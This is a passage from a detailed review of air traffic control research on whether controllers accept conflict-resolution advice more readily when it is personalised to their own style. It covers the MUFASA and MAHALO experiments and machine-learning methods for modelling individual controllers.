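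Westin describes 16 runs with advice for each of the 16 controllers, or 256 in total, but reports that they accepted 337 of 512 advisories. The results fit the larger total. The 56.6% acceptance rate for nonconformal advisories is 145 out of 256, and no whole number out of 128, which is half the smaller total, gives that percentage. Westin also reports that controllers rejected 64 of 256 conformal advisories. Most probably each controller went through the 16 scenarios twice, once by consent and once by exception, and the description of the procedure covers only one pass. The statistical tests compare the 16 controllers with themselves, so the sample size is 16 with either total.

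### From seconds to a cost

Westin timed the response to each advisory but not the work that followed a rejection. A rough calculation can fill the gap. Let *s* be the number of seconds a controller needs to solve the conflict without help. With an advisory, the average time is the response time, plus *s* in the share of cases that end in rejection:

*own solution: 4.9 + 0.25s*

*colleague's solution: 5.9 + 0.43s*

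If *s* is 30 seconds, about the middle value in the NASA study when software detected the conflicts, the averages are 12 and 19 seconds. Slower responses account for only one second of the difference, and the other six seconds are spent solving conflicts again after the extra rejections. Designers who want to save time should therefore focus more on how often controllers reject advice than on how quickly they read it.

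The same sums show that advice can save time even when controllers often reject it. On average, a colleague's solution saves time if *s* is more than about 10 seconds, and a replay of the controller's own solution does if *s* is more than about 6.5 seconds. But a controller who already has a plan needs almost no time to solve the conflict, so any advisory delays them, even one that agrees with the plan.

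All this assumes that controllers in a real centre would answer as quickly as they did at Shannon, which they may not. The controllers at Shannon knew that every advisory was safe. At work they would have to check the advice themselves, particularly if it surprised them, which would make disagreement slower.

The simulator also ran at four times normal speed, so a controller who thought for 5.9 seconds used about 24 seconds of flying time, and the one-second gap equalled four. People may hurry in a fast simulation, though they don't think four times faster. Westin and colleagues later repeated the experiment at twice normal speed with the nine Swedish trainees from the previous section. The median response to a colleague's solution took 10.2 seconds with one version of the display and 13.3 with another. Those responses took about twice as long as the ones at Shannon, but they used a similar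 amount of flying time, 20 to 27 seconds. Trainees may be slower, and these ones also had to rate their agreement when they responded. Still, controllers seem to take longer when they have more time, so the one-second gap is not a good guide to what would happen in a control room.

The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own solutions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's (66.7%). The difference is in the same direction as the Shannon result, but it is only two advisories and could easily be chance. The researchers also found no reliable difference in response times.

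Neither experiment found that disagreement noticeably increased workload. At Shannon, controllers rated runs with a colleague's solution no more difficult than runs with their own. The trainees rated them slightly more difficult, but that difference was also within chance. These ratings covered the whole run, not just the few seconds when the advisory was on screen, so they could easily have missed a short burst of extra effort.

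Two other features of the Shannon experiment affect the size of the acceptance gap. Controllers could not change levels, so anyone who would normally have solved the conflict that way saw a replay of their second choice. This would make the gap look smaller. The researchers also chose the colleague's solution because it was different, which would make the gap look larger, since an ordinary algorithm would sometimes propose what the controller wanted anyway. The gap of 18 percentage points is therefore between matching advice and deliberately contrasting advice, and a personal model would probably gain less than that over a single algorithm for everyone.

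### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

Controllers rejected 25% of the advisories that repeated their own solutions and 43% of those that used a colleague's. The 25% is a kind of baseline for the cost of disagreement, because controllers would apparently have rejected that share even if the colleague's advice had matched their own. Replaying a controller's own solutions removed only about two-fifths of the rejections.

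The simplest explanation is that controllers don't always solve the same conflict the same way (see the previous section). Some may also have learned from the first session. A controller who turned an aircraft the wrong way in week one and regretted it would have good reason to reject the same turn in week four. The researchers had also invited them to look for a better solution.

Controllers took 7.2 seconds to reject a colleague's solution, compared with 6.0 seconds to reject a replay of their own. Westin had expected them to reject a colleague's solution quickly, because it was further from what they wanted. He suggests that some of the rejected replays no longer matched the controller's preference at all, perhaps because the controller remembered them as poor solutions. A colleague's solution may also have taken longer to reject because it was unfamiliar but reasonable, and so needed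 more thought.

Controllers may instead have objected to the adviser, not the advice, perhaps because they distrusted a machine or disliked anyone telling them what to do. Westin and colleagues tested this with five experienced Swedish controllers. They told participants before one set of runs that an air traffic controller had made all the advisories, and before the other set that automation had generated them. The box on the screen repeated the label. Within each set, some advisories matched the participant's own style and others came from a colleague.

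The participants accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so the experiment could hardly show an effect of the label or of the match. Two people agreed that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. One commented that there was no reason to distrust the suggestions.

The participants did rate the two advisers differently, although the solutions were the same. On average, they rated the "human" solutions as safer, more efficient and, by the widest margin, more like their own, and the "automated" ones as riskier and harder to work with. Because there were so few participants, and part of one participant's data was lost, this only hints at a bias against machines. It is not evidence that such a bias caused the rejections at Shannon.

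The high acceptance rate overstates agreement, because these controllers sometimes pressed "accept" when they disagreed. Counting rejections misses these cases. Accepting the advice anyway takes no extra time, but it gives up whatever protection a second opinion was supposed to provide.

### Why did they accept more advice in busy traffic?

Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busier Shannon scenarios, with 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector, and 57.0% in the quieter ones, with 3 to 8. This gap is about as large as the difference in acceptance between a controller's own solutions and a colleague's.

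Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. They responded slightly faster in busy traffic (5.1 seconds on average, compared with 5.7), though this could be chance (p = .059). In the interviews, several said they had felt "driven" by the solution space diagram and had cut short their own assessment when the workload was high.

Disagreement does more harm when time is short, but controllers may also be less likely to notice a reason to disagree. In their agreement ratings, controllers rated their own solutions 0.61 standard deviations above their colleagues' in quiet traffic, but only 0.33 above in busy traffic. This would fit with their paying less attention to the difference, although the change is not statistically reliable. They also agreed with the advice more overall when traffic was busy, perhaps because they were glad of the help or because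 they had not looked closely enough to find anything wrong.

The response times are less consistent with the idea that controllers stop checking advice in busy traffic. In busy traffic, controllers responded to their own solutions in 4.5 seconds and to a colleague's in 5.8, a gap of 1.3 seconds. In quiet traffic, the times were 5.4 and 6.1 seconds, a gap of 0.7. If controllers had stopped checking altogether when traffic was busy, the gap should have disappeared. This comparison is not statistically reliable, but it suggests that at least some controllers still noticed when the advice differed from what they would have done.

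Another problem with the comparison is that the busy and quiet scenarios contained different conflicts. Scenarios 1 and 4 were the busy ones, and if the numbering is the same as in Westin's analysis of consistency, they contained the two conflicts on which controllers agreed most. Controllers are more likely to accept a colleague's solution to a conflict like that, however many other aircraft are around. To separate the effect of traffic from the effect of the conflict, researchers would have to put the same conflict into both busy and quiet traffic.

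### A tool that nobody uses

Controllers may stop looking at advice if it wastes their time often enough. The centre then keeps paying for the tool but gets no benefit, even when the advice would have helped. This can happen early because, as Westin and colleagues point out, controllers may not trust a system until they have used it, and may not use it until they trust it.

*An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation* describes preliminary trials in which Borst, Westin and Hilburn gave an early version of the solution space diagram to three retired controllers and two aerospace students. The controllers doubted the diagram's accuracy and usefulness, and the researchers think they relied on their own judgement instead. The controllers lost separation in half of the scenarios, while the students never did. However, the controllers also had a lower-resolution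 screen, which made distances harder to judge, so their distrust of the diagram may not have caused the losses.

Controllers can also keep a tool but use it for something other than its intended purpose. Westin describes research on URET, an American aid that warned of conflicts further ahead. Controllers found that its warnings often came after they had spotted the conflict. They used it mainly to amend routes and to replace the paper strips on which they recorded flight details.

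Westin also writes that acceptance problems thwarted several earlier attempts to introduce advanced conflict-resolution software. The histories of three well-known projects only weakly support this claim.

**AERA** (Automated En Route Air Traffic Control) was an American programme to automate controllers' decisions in stages. In the final stage, AERA 3, software was to find and resolve conflicts by itself while people supervised. Domogala's *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation, traces AERA 3 to 1981, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers. In his memoir *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024), Nelson, an engineer who worked on it, recalls that teams of controllers took part in the planning. He thinks the engineers had some success in persuading them that supervision would be better than constant tactical control.

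AERA depended on new computers that the FAA was buying under a much larger programme, the Advanced Automation System. Li (1994), in *Advanced Automation System*, told Congress that the programme was in trouble because its plan was too ambitious and the FAA had supervised the contractor poorly and been slow to decide what it wanted. In 1994 the agency cancelled the part meant to support AERA. Dillingham (1998) reports in *Air Traffic Control* that the agency had by then spent an estimated $2.6 billion on the whole programme and wasted $1.5 billion of it.

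Nelson blames Congress for the cancellation and says that those involved still disagree about what went wrong. Neither his account nor the official ones attribute the cancellation to controllers rejecting the advice. Very little of AERA reached controllers. By 2011, the only function Nelson knew to be in use was a version of its flight-plan probe, which looks ahead for conflicts.

ARC 2000 was a project at Eurocontrol's research centre in Brétigny, France. Brüggen, in *Will we ever automate the tasks of the ATCO?*, remembers it as a system for sending automated clearances to aircraft without a controller. Westin groups it with AERA and a later European project, PHARE. In Westin's account, developers realised that full automation was not feasible and that a human had to keep control, so they turned several parts of these projects into decision aids. ARC 2000 therefore seems to have changed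 direction because of the technology's limits, before controllers had a finished product to refuse. According to the abstract of *Failures in the automation of air traffic control*, no one has ever made a serious attempt to automate the job.

**CORA** (Controller Resolution Assistant) is the closest of the three to the advisory systems in this report. Eurocontrol wanted it to resolve conflicts more as a controller would, so its developers built a library of controllers' strategies. For each conflict, it listed typically about four solutions and marked the one with the best score. The developers hoped to cover what at least 80% of controllers would do.

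It isn't clear why CORA ended, but its small-scale trials showed what slowed controllers down. Experienced controllers liked the tool overall but hesitated before accepting its solutions. They often stopped to check a proposal and sometimes doubted that it would solve the conflict. They also spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they preferred.

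## Does personalised advice work better than optimised advice?

MUFASA compared each controller's own solution with a colleague's. A control centre buying advisory software would instead choose between personal advice and its usual alternative, an algorithm that looks for the best solution by some fixed measure. MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), a later European project with several of the same researchers, compared these two kinds of advice with each other and with a third, modelled on controllers as a group. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues found that the result depended on the country and the conflict. Personal advice did clearly better than optimised advice in one of four comparisons and clearly worse in another, and the other two had no clear winner.

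### The experiment

The team ran the experiment in Italy in December 2021 and January 2022, and then in Sweden. According to MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022), 16 en-route controllers took part at the Malmö centre in March and April 2022. Westin and colleagues report 34 participants in all but discarded faulty data from two, which left 18 Italians and 14 Swedes. The Italians had an average of 21 years in the job and the Swedes 16.5.

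As in MUFASA, each controller attended two sessions. In the first, they solved 36 conflicts by hand: six different conflicts, six times each. Every conflict involved two aircraft at the same level with a CPA of zero, in a sector with up to 22 aircraft. Each run lasted two and a half minutes at twice normal speed.

The same controllers returned six weeks later in Italy and four weeks later in Sweden, and faced two of the six conflicts again. The tracks crossed at 68 degrees in one conflict and at 134 degrees, closer to head-on, in the other. This time an automated agent did the routine work, such as handing flights over to the next sector, detected the conflict, and proposed a new heading for one of the two aircraft. Each controller met each conflict nine times, once for each combination of three sources of advice and three levels of explanation.

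Controllers could carry out the advice unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its level. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, written by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues between the two simulations, reported that outright rejection had been rare in Italy. That finding means little if the Italian controllers had no way to reject the advice, as the later paper states.

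The simulator paused after each response so that the controller could rate agreement with the advice from 0 to 100. The controller then used six-point scales to rate whether the system had solved the conflict as they would have and whether they understood the suggestion. The researchers also measured how far the controller had corrected the advice, as the difference between the advice's target CPA and the CPA the controller chose.

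### Where the three kinds of advice came from

The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's own choices, but they had too few recordings, and the personal networks performed inadequately. They instead looked for a repeated pattern in each controller's six solutions to a conflict, such as always turning the same aircraft right to pass behind the other, and built the personal advice from that pattern by hand. Linköping University's *MAHALO* describes this as conventional data analysis, rather than the machine learning used for the other two models.

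A few controllers in each country had a clear pattern. Most varied the aircraft, the side and the distance from one repetition to the next, so the researchers had to infer a preference that the recordings barely showed. Bonelli and colleagues had described the personal advice as an exact replay of one of the controller's earlier solutions, but advice based on a pattern across several solutions may not match anything the controller did. If a controller let the aircraft pass at 6 miles three times and at 12 miles three times, the average is 9 miles, a distance that controller never chose.

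In their 2015 experiment with Swedish trainees, Westin and colleagues based each trainee's "personal" advice on an average of that trainee's four solutions. They later suspected that this averaging was one reason matching advice had made so little difference.

The advice always gave a new heading to only one aircraft, so it could not match controllers who had solved the conflict by turning both slightly. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, acknowledges that the advice did not suit them.

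The group model had enough data to train a network. Its input was an image of the solution space diagram, and its output was one of 16 bands of heading change, most of them five degrees wide. The Italian version was trained on 720 solutions by Italian controllers. The Swedish version was trained on 1,296 solutions, but about 56% of them were the same 720 Italian ones. If controllers' habits differ between centres, as earlier trials in Lisbon and Malmö suggested, this was a poor model of the Swedish group.

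The optimised model was built around modified voltage potential, a method that treats aircraft as electric charges, and used no controller's choices. Each aircraft is attracted to its destination and repelled by other aircraft, so its path bends around the conflict and back. A second program learned by trial and error how much separation the method should aim for and how far ahead it should act. The researchers scored this program on keeping aircraft separated with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

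This program had different options to choose from in the two countries and produced very different advice. In Italy the advice came 20 seconds into the run, with a turn of around 15 degrees and a target CPA of 6.6 miles in one conflict and 7.7 in the other. In Sweden it came 96 to 114 seconds into the run, with target CPAs of 10.7 and 10.5 miles.

The right-angle crossing at 450 knots from the earlier section shows roughly how much this matters. If the second session also ran at double speed, the Swedish advice came at least two and a half minutes of flying time later than the Italian advice. An aircraft that turns six minutes before the crossing point and aims to miss the other by 6.6 miles needs a turn of 12 degrees and flies 1.8 extra miles. If it turns two and a half minutes later and aims for 10.7 miles, it needs a turn of 34 degrees and flies 7.3 extra miles. The Swedish advice was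 therefore "optimised" only within the options the researchers had allowed, and a program free to minimise the detour would have advised something closer to the Italian solution.

### Results in the four cases

The table gives the main results for each country and conflict. The corrections are average distances in nautical miles.

| Country and crossing angle | Target CPA of the optimised advice | Agreement | Correction: personal, group, optimised | Rated most like the controller's own solution |
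|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 NM | Optimised above personal and group | 1.62, 1.52, 0.54 | Optimised |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 NM | No overall difference | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 NM | Personal and optimised above group | 0.70, 1.45, 2.02 | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 NM | Personal and group above optimised | Largest for optimised | Personal and group |

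In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers generally executed the optimised advice unchanged but tended to adjust the personal and group advice slightly. They agreed with the optimised advice significantly more than with the personal (p = .028) or group advice (p = .021), and their corrections to it were about a third as large.

The result was reversed, and clearer, in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, where controllers agreed much more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice (p < .001 for both). They generally left personal and group advice unchanged but often changed optimised advice, sometimes by turning the aircraft in the opposite direction.

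In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, controllers gave group advice lower agreement ratings than personal or optimised advice, and took longer to respond to it than to personal advice. Personal advice needed the smallest corrections and optimised advice the largest, but none of the differences between pairs was statistically reliable. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the source of advice had an overall effect only on workload, which rose from personal to optimised advice (p = .044), though again no single pair differed reliably.

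Participants agreed more with personalised advice in one comparison and more with optimised advice in another. The other two comparisons found no clear difference, but with only 14 or 18 participants, they could easily have missed a real one.

The comparison between personal and group advice matters just as much to a control centre, because a group model needs no data from each new controller. Personal advice got higher agreement ratings than group advice in only one of the four cases, and the group model in that case was trained mostly on controllers from another country. Personal advice had its best result in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, but group advice did equally well there. Swedish controllers disliked the optimised advice in that conflict, but the centre could have avoided giving it without a profile of each controller.

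### When "personal" advice was not personal

Similarity ratings explain part of the split. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personalised advice, which was meant to copy them. The difference was statistically reliable with the simplest display (p = .005). This case shows that a program with no data on a controller can come closer to what that controller wants than a personal model based on six recordings. It does not show that controllers prefer an optimiser's solutions to their own, because the personal model failed to reproduce their solutions.

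The results make more sense if we sort the advice by how similar controllers thought it was to their own solutions, rather than by its label. In all three cases where agreement differed, controllers agreed most with the advice they rated as most like their own. However, they gave both ratings during the same pause, which weakens this evidence because someone who likes a suggestion may readily believe that they would have done the same.

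Westin and colleagues blame the small number of recordings for the weakness of the personal models. The way the team made the recordings may also have contributed. In Italy the optimised advice came earlier than most of the personal advice and used smaller turns. But in the first session controllers had to find the conflict themselves, among as many as 22 aircraft moving at double speed. Their turns may have been later and larger because this took time, not because they would have chosen such turns with an early warning. In the second session the software found the conflict for them, so a small early turn became possible. Personal advice based on their earlier timing would have included the delay. The experiment did not test this explanation, which would apply to any system that learns from controllers working without help.

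Familiarity may also have changed the controllers' preferences. By the end of the second session, each controller had encountered both conflicts 15 times and may have found a better solution than the ones they had recorded.

### The separation a controller usually keeps

Westin and colleagues noticed that controllers in the first session tended to split into two groups by how much separation they usually left between aircraft. For each conflict, the researchers therefore divided controllers into two equal groups and compared how they had reacted to the optimised advice. One group's usual CPA was near the target of that advice, and the other's was further away.

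The "near" group mostly reacted better. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, half of the near group did not correct the CPA, while the median correction in the far group was 2.57 miles. The near group also accepted the advice more readily. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, the median correction was 1.05 miles in the near group and 3.24 miles in the far group. Both groups reduced the separation there, as expected when the advice aimed for twice the legal minimum. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, the near group responded faster with the simplest display and reported less workload with the intermediate one.

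The groups in these comparisons were small, with nine people in each Italian group and seven in each Swedish one. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four cases allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach significance by chance. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, ten of which favour the near group. The comparisons are not independent, because the same people supplied all the measures, but such a lopsided result is unlikely to be pure luck. Controllers probably react better to advice that leaves about as much room as they usually leave.

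Separation margin is therefore the preference with the best evidence behind it in MAHALO, but it is also the only one the team used to divide controllers into groups. Nobody knows whether dividing them by which aircraft they usually turned, to which side, or when would have predicted their reactions better.

Margin also poorly explains why optimised advice won in one case and lost in another. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, half of the controllers had a usual CPA more than 2.5 miles from the optimised target of 6.6 miles. They must have averaged more than 9.1 miles, because averaging less than 4.1 would mean routinely losing separation. Yet optimised advice did best in this conflict, and controllers as a whole moved it by only half a mile. With the simplest display, the controllers far from the target even agreed with the advice more than those near it did. In the 134-degree conflict,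 half of the Italians were within a mile of the optimised target, but optimised advice had no advantage.

The optimised advice was similar in the two Swedish conflicts. It came late in both, had almost the same target distance, and differed about equally from what controllers usually did. But controllers agreed with it as much as with personalised advice in one conflict and far less in the other. Something else must have differed, perhaps the choice of aircraft or the direction of the turn.

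Comparing the countries cannot answer the question either. The Swedish advice aimed for a larger separation, but it also came later, and the Swedes had a reject option and a group model trained on different data. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

### Why more explanation sometimes lowered acceptance

MAHALO also tested *transparency*, meaning how much the system shows about why it proposes a solution. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The intermediate one added the solution space diagram. The fullest one also included text explaining the solution and stating the target CPA.

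Transparency had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded. The researchers had expected controllers to respond better when they could see more, but any trend was in the opposite direction. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, fuller explanations raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice.

Westin and colleagues think the explanation made it easier for controllers to notice when advice differed from their usual practice. Suppose a controller who usually keeps aircraft nine miles apart receives advice to turn one of them right by 15 degrees. On the simplest display, the turn looks reasonable. If a text gives the target as 6.6 miles, the controller can see that this is less separation than they prefer, and may add five degrees. The same text would reassure a controller who usually aims for 6.5 miles. The results broadly fit this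 account. As explanations became fuller, the near group's response to optimised advice stayed the same or improved, while the far group's generally got worse.

On this reading, the drop in agreement with personal advice is further evidence that the personal models were inaccurate. If the advice had used the controller's own target, showing that target should not have lowered agreement.

Lower acceptance can also be the right outcome. CORDIS gives the example of automation that works badly, where an explanation should make controllers trust the advice less. In MAHALO, however, when a controller changed a 6.6-mile solution to nine miles, both distances were legal, so the controller was not correcting an error. The explanation stated what the system was aiming for, which gave the controller a reason to object, but it gave them no reason to change their mind because it did not argue that the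 system's aim was better than their own solution. Westin and colleagues propose explanations that make this argument as the next step.

A separate European project, ARTIMATION, also found limited benefits from explanation. Its 21 participants, 11 professional controllers and 10 students, saw a proposed solution on its own, with a heat map of possible solutions, or with a visual story of how the system had reached it. Hurter, Degas and colleagues conclude in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024) that explanations are not always necessary. The professionals doubted that the pictures would improve performance in conflict resolution, and participants saw more use for them in planning, when there is more time to look at them.

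### Does the evidence support the authors' conclusion?

A cautious conclusion is that controllers tend to respond better to advice that resembles what they would do themselves, whether or not the software has any information about them. MAHALO's personal models did not reliably produce such advice. Westin and colleagues conclude more broadly that the study "has demonstrated that personalization helps" to make advice more acceptable and easier to work with, but their results do not support so general a claim. CORDIS reports more accurately that personalisation had an effect "but not in a uniform direction".

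The project's guidelines overstate the case further. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) say that MAHALO and MUFASA demonstrated faster responses. But controllers in MAHALO responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in only one of the four cases, and never reliably faster than to optimised advice. According to another guideline, advice based on the group's preferences does not increase acceptance or agreement. Yet Swedish controllers clearly preferred it to optimised advice in the 134-degree conflict.

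Cocchioni and colleagues also argue that personalised advice needs less explanation, and that it brought the highest benefits when little was given. This is plausible when the advice matches the controller's own solution, because the controller already knows the reasons for it. But in the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated personal advice with the simplest display as significantly less like their own solution than the optimised alternative.

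A second set of guidelines, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), credits both ARTIMATION and MAHALO with establishing that personalisation can improve acceptance. By their description, however, the three conditions in the ARTIMATION experiment differed in how the system explained a solution, not in whose preferences the solution followed, so the experiment adds nothing to the comparison between personal and optimised advice. The guidelines also mention that participants had rejected some valid solutions only because these did not match their own strategy. This is evidence that disagreement happens, but not that a personal model would prevent it.

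### Studies since MAHALO

No published study from 2023 to late 2026 appears to have repeated MAHALO's comparison of personal, group and optimised advice. The closest work, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, is more favourable to personal advice than MAHALO was.

In *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, Guleria (2024) recorded eight controllers resolving conflicts in a simulated Singapore sector and trained models to imitate them. In a later test with professional controllers, participants chose solutions that matched their own strategies in over 70% of the scenarios. The strength of this result depends on the alternatives they were offered. If there were two options, random choice would produce a 50% match, and the solution that matched a controller's strategy may sometimes also have been the more efficient one.

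*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes a follow-up by Guleria, Pham and Alam that is closer to MAHALO's question. Controllers received advice that imitated their own usual behaviour, advice that minimised travel time, and a compromise between the two. They liked the imitation best, with the compromise close behind, and accepted the time-saving advice least. This agrees with the Swedish 134-degree result and conflicts with the Italian 68-degree one. According to the survey, the Singapore researchers had recorded more than 570 conflict scenarios to model two controllers, compared with 36 for each controller in MAHALO. Better personal models may therefore explain the better result for personalised advice, but the optimiser and the controllers also differed.

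Those two controllers also reacted differently to each other's solutions. One was highly consistent and accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the first controller's approach when it seemed more efficient. Guleria and colleagues ask whether matching advice to the controller matters mainly for experienced controllers with settled habits. A sample of two is too small to answer that, and most of MAHALO's participants varied their solutions despite long experience.

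The survey concludes that individually personalised models tend to achieve the highest acceptance, although it describes MAHALO's effects as inconsistent. Support for this conclusion comes mostly from MUFASA, which did not test optimised advice, and from the small Singapore studies.

In January 2026, Kent and colleagues in Britain proposed showing controllers the solutions of their software agent, Mallard, and asking them to accept each one or describe a strategy they would prefer. Mallard displays how it has classified the conflict and which strategy it has chosen, so controllers could object to the reasoning as well as the manoeuvre. The group proposes this as future work to extend one shared library of strategies, not to model each controller.

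## How can software learn one controller's preferences?

The personalised advice in MUFASA replayed old recordings, and the MAHALO researchers built theirs by hand. A tool in daily use would encounter conflicts for which it has no recorded solution from the controller, so it would have to predict what that controller would do. Researchers have tried to train programs to do this in several ways, which differ in the program's input, output and training signal.

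### Copying commands from a picture

In *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional neural networks with images of the solution space diagram as input. Whenever a participant gave an aircraft a command, the simulator saved the command with an image of that aircraft's diagram. Convolutional networks pass small filters over an image to pick out edges and corners, then combine these into larger shapes.

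Each participant had three networks. One predicted the type of command (a new heading, a new speed or a direct route to a waypoint), one its direction and one its size. Each network gave every option a probability, and training raised the probability of the option the participant had chosen. The size network used coarse bands. Heading changes had three (up to 10 degrees, 10 to 45, and more than 45), so turns of 15 and 40 degrees counted as the same answer.

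The 12 participants were university staff and students, not professional controllers, though some had taken a five-day control course. Each completed four 20-minute runs with ten conflicts per run. The researchers trained the networks on the first three runs and tested them on the fourth.

Plain accuracy can flatter a network. If a participant turns aircraft left 95 times in 100, a network that always answers "left" is 95% accurate and has learned nothing about the other five cases. Van Rooijen and colleagues therefore scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a choice between left and right it is

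*MCC = (LL × RR − LR × RL) / √((LL + LR)(LL + RL)(RR + LR)(RR + RL))*

where LR, for example, is the number of times the network predicted left and the participant turned right. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always answers "left" scores 0.

The personal networks averaged 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type. Results varied a lot between people. *Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of slides on the same experiment, reports plain accuracy of 96% for one participant's directions and 43% for another's command types.

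To measure the gain from personalisation, the researchers also trained general networks on random samples from all 12 people. The personal networks' MCC was 0.08 higher on average (p = .02). One participant gained 0.20, while for two others the personal networks matched the general ones or did worse. If a person uses two options equally often and the network errs equally in both directions, accuracy is (1 + MCC)/2, so a gain of 0.08 raises accuracy by about four percentage points.

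Even that may overstate the benefit to a control centre. The researchers trained each general network on only as many examples as a personal one, which is a fair way to test whether people differ. But a centre with 12 controllers could train its general network on 12 times as much data, which would probably improve it.

### Rewarding solutions that resemble the controller's

In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a score and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. The designer decides what earns a good score, and can base part of it on how closely the program's actions match a controller's.

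In an early attempt, *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* (2018), Regtuit and colleagues had operators demonstrate how they solved conflicts. The program then applied similar strategies to slightly different conflicts without new demonstrations. The task was simple. According to Guleria, Tran and colleagues in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, it involved only two aircraft, crossing at 45, 90 or 135 degrees, and the operator could move only one of them, chosen in advance. Westin and colleagues describe the result as a group model based on best practices, so the study is better evidence that a program can learn a strategy than that it can distinguish one controller from another.

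Tran, Pham and colleagues, in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, worked with a single controller, who solved 500 computer-generated conflicts. Each had five aircraft at the same speed, two of them in conflict. The controller dragged a turning point on the screen until one aircraft's path was clear of all the others. The program received 20 numbers describing how close that aircraft would come to each of the other four, and where. It had to answer with the coordinates of a turning point. Its score was a penalty:

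*penalty = λ₁ × (lost separation) + λ₂ × (distance from the controller's turning point)*

Tran and colleagues set λ₁ at 1,000 and λ₂ at 1.5, so an unsafe solution carried a far larger penalty than an unfamiliar one. After training on 400 of the conflicts, the program placed its turning point within about 10 nautical miles of the controller's in more than 65 of the other 100.

Ten miles is a generous threshold for counting a turning point as close. If an aircraft flies 30 miles on its new heading, a turning point 10 miles to one side means a heading about 18 degrees different. A point 4 miles left of the original track and another 4 miles right of it are 8 miles apart, so a program could turn the aircraft to the opposite side from the controller's choice and still count as close. Tran and colleagues also did not compare their program with a group model, so the experiment provides little evidence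 about personal style.

Guleria tried reinforcement learning on a larger set of recordings from one experienced controller. Every two minutes the program could change an aircraft's heading in steps of 15 degrees. It lost points for straying from the controller's chosen path and from the original route. It kept the aircraft separated in all but one of 612 scenarios. But for conflicts at one waypoint, it turned the aircraft in the opposite direction to the controller. Guleria suggests that the scoring encouraged the program to turn at once, because these conflicts appeared early.

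Unlike pure imitation, this method can include safety in the score. The main trade-off is that the designer has to set the weights for safety, resemblance to the controller and efficiency, and a program can score well while giving up some resemblance.

### Predicting the whole manoeuvre

Van Rooijen's networks predicted one command at a time. A controller who turns an aircraft also has to bring it back, and may care as much about the return as the turn. Guleria therefore split the manoeuvre into five predictions:

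1. which aircraft to move
2. how far before the loss of separation to start
3. how many degrees to turn
4. how far to let the aircraft stray from its route
5. at which waypoint it should rejoin the route

Guleria trained the software to predict the controller's recorded manoeuvre from numbers such as the crossing angle and the distances to the conflict point. The software made its predictions in steps, and each prediction became an input to the next, so the predicted turn could depend on which aircraft the controller was predicted to turn. Each step used a random forest, which combines the predictions of several hundred decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data.

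The recordings came from the simulated Singapore sector described earlier and covered only heading changes. Controllers A and B had distinct styles and each got a personal model, based on 612 conflicts for A and 571 for B. Guleria pooled the recordings of controllers who did not know the airspace, because they solved conflicts in similar ways. The table shows the results on conflicts not used for training.

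| Prediction | Controller A | Controller B | Pooled group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft to move | 94.6% correct | 92.7% correct | 93.5% correct |
| Where to start (average error) | 4.3 NM | 3.5 NM | 5.3 NM |
| Turn (average error) | 5.5° | 5.2° | 5.3° |
| Distance from route (average error) | 1.2 NM | 1.6 NM | 1.8 NM |
| Waypoint to rejoin | 93.9% correct | 99.2% correct | 77.1% correct |

A 4.3-mile error in the starting point is about half a minute of flying. In one of Guleria's examples, controller A turned flight SQ160 left 6.26 minutes before the loss of separation and let it stray 14.8 miles. The model predicted the same aircraft, side and return waypoint, with the turn starting 6.19 minutes before the loss of separation and a distance of 12.3 miles.

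These models did much better than a simple rule would. Guleria and colleagues report that controller A moved the aircraft that was farther from the conflict point in 432 of 612 cases, so a program that always chose the farther aircraft would be right 71% of the time. Controller B moved the nearer aircraft in 323 of 571 cases, so always choosing the nearer one would be right only 57% of the time.

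That earlier paper also reports average errors of only 0.38 and 0.52 miles in the starting point, about a tenth of those in the thesis. The thesis figures are safer to rely on, because the paper's list of features included the distance from the conflict point to the start of the manoeuvre, which may explain its smaller errors. If the model received that distance as an input, it already had most of the information needed to predict the starting point.

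The table does not show how much A or B gained from a personal model, because Guleria tested each model only on the people whose recordings had trained it. Measuring the gain for A would require testing the group model on A's choices. The gain may not be large, since the group model predicted which aircraft several controllers would move about as well as the personal models did for A and B. The group model did worse on the return waypoint, which Guleria attributes to some controllers' different habits and to the small, uneven samples.

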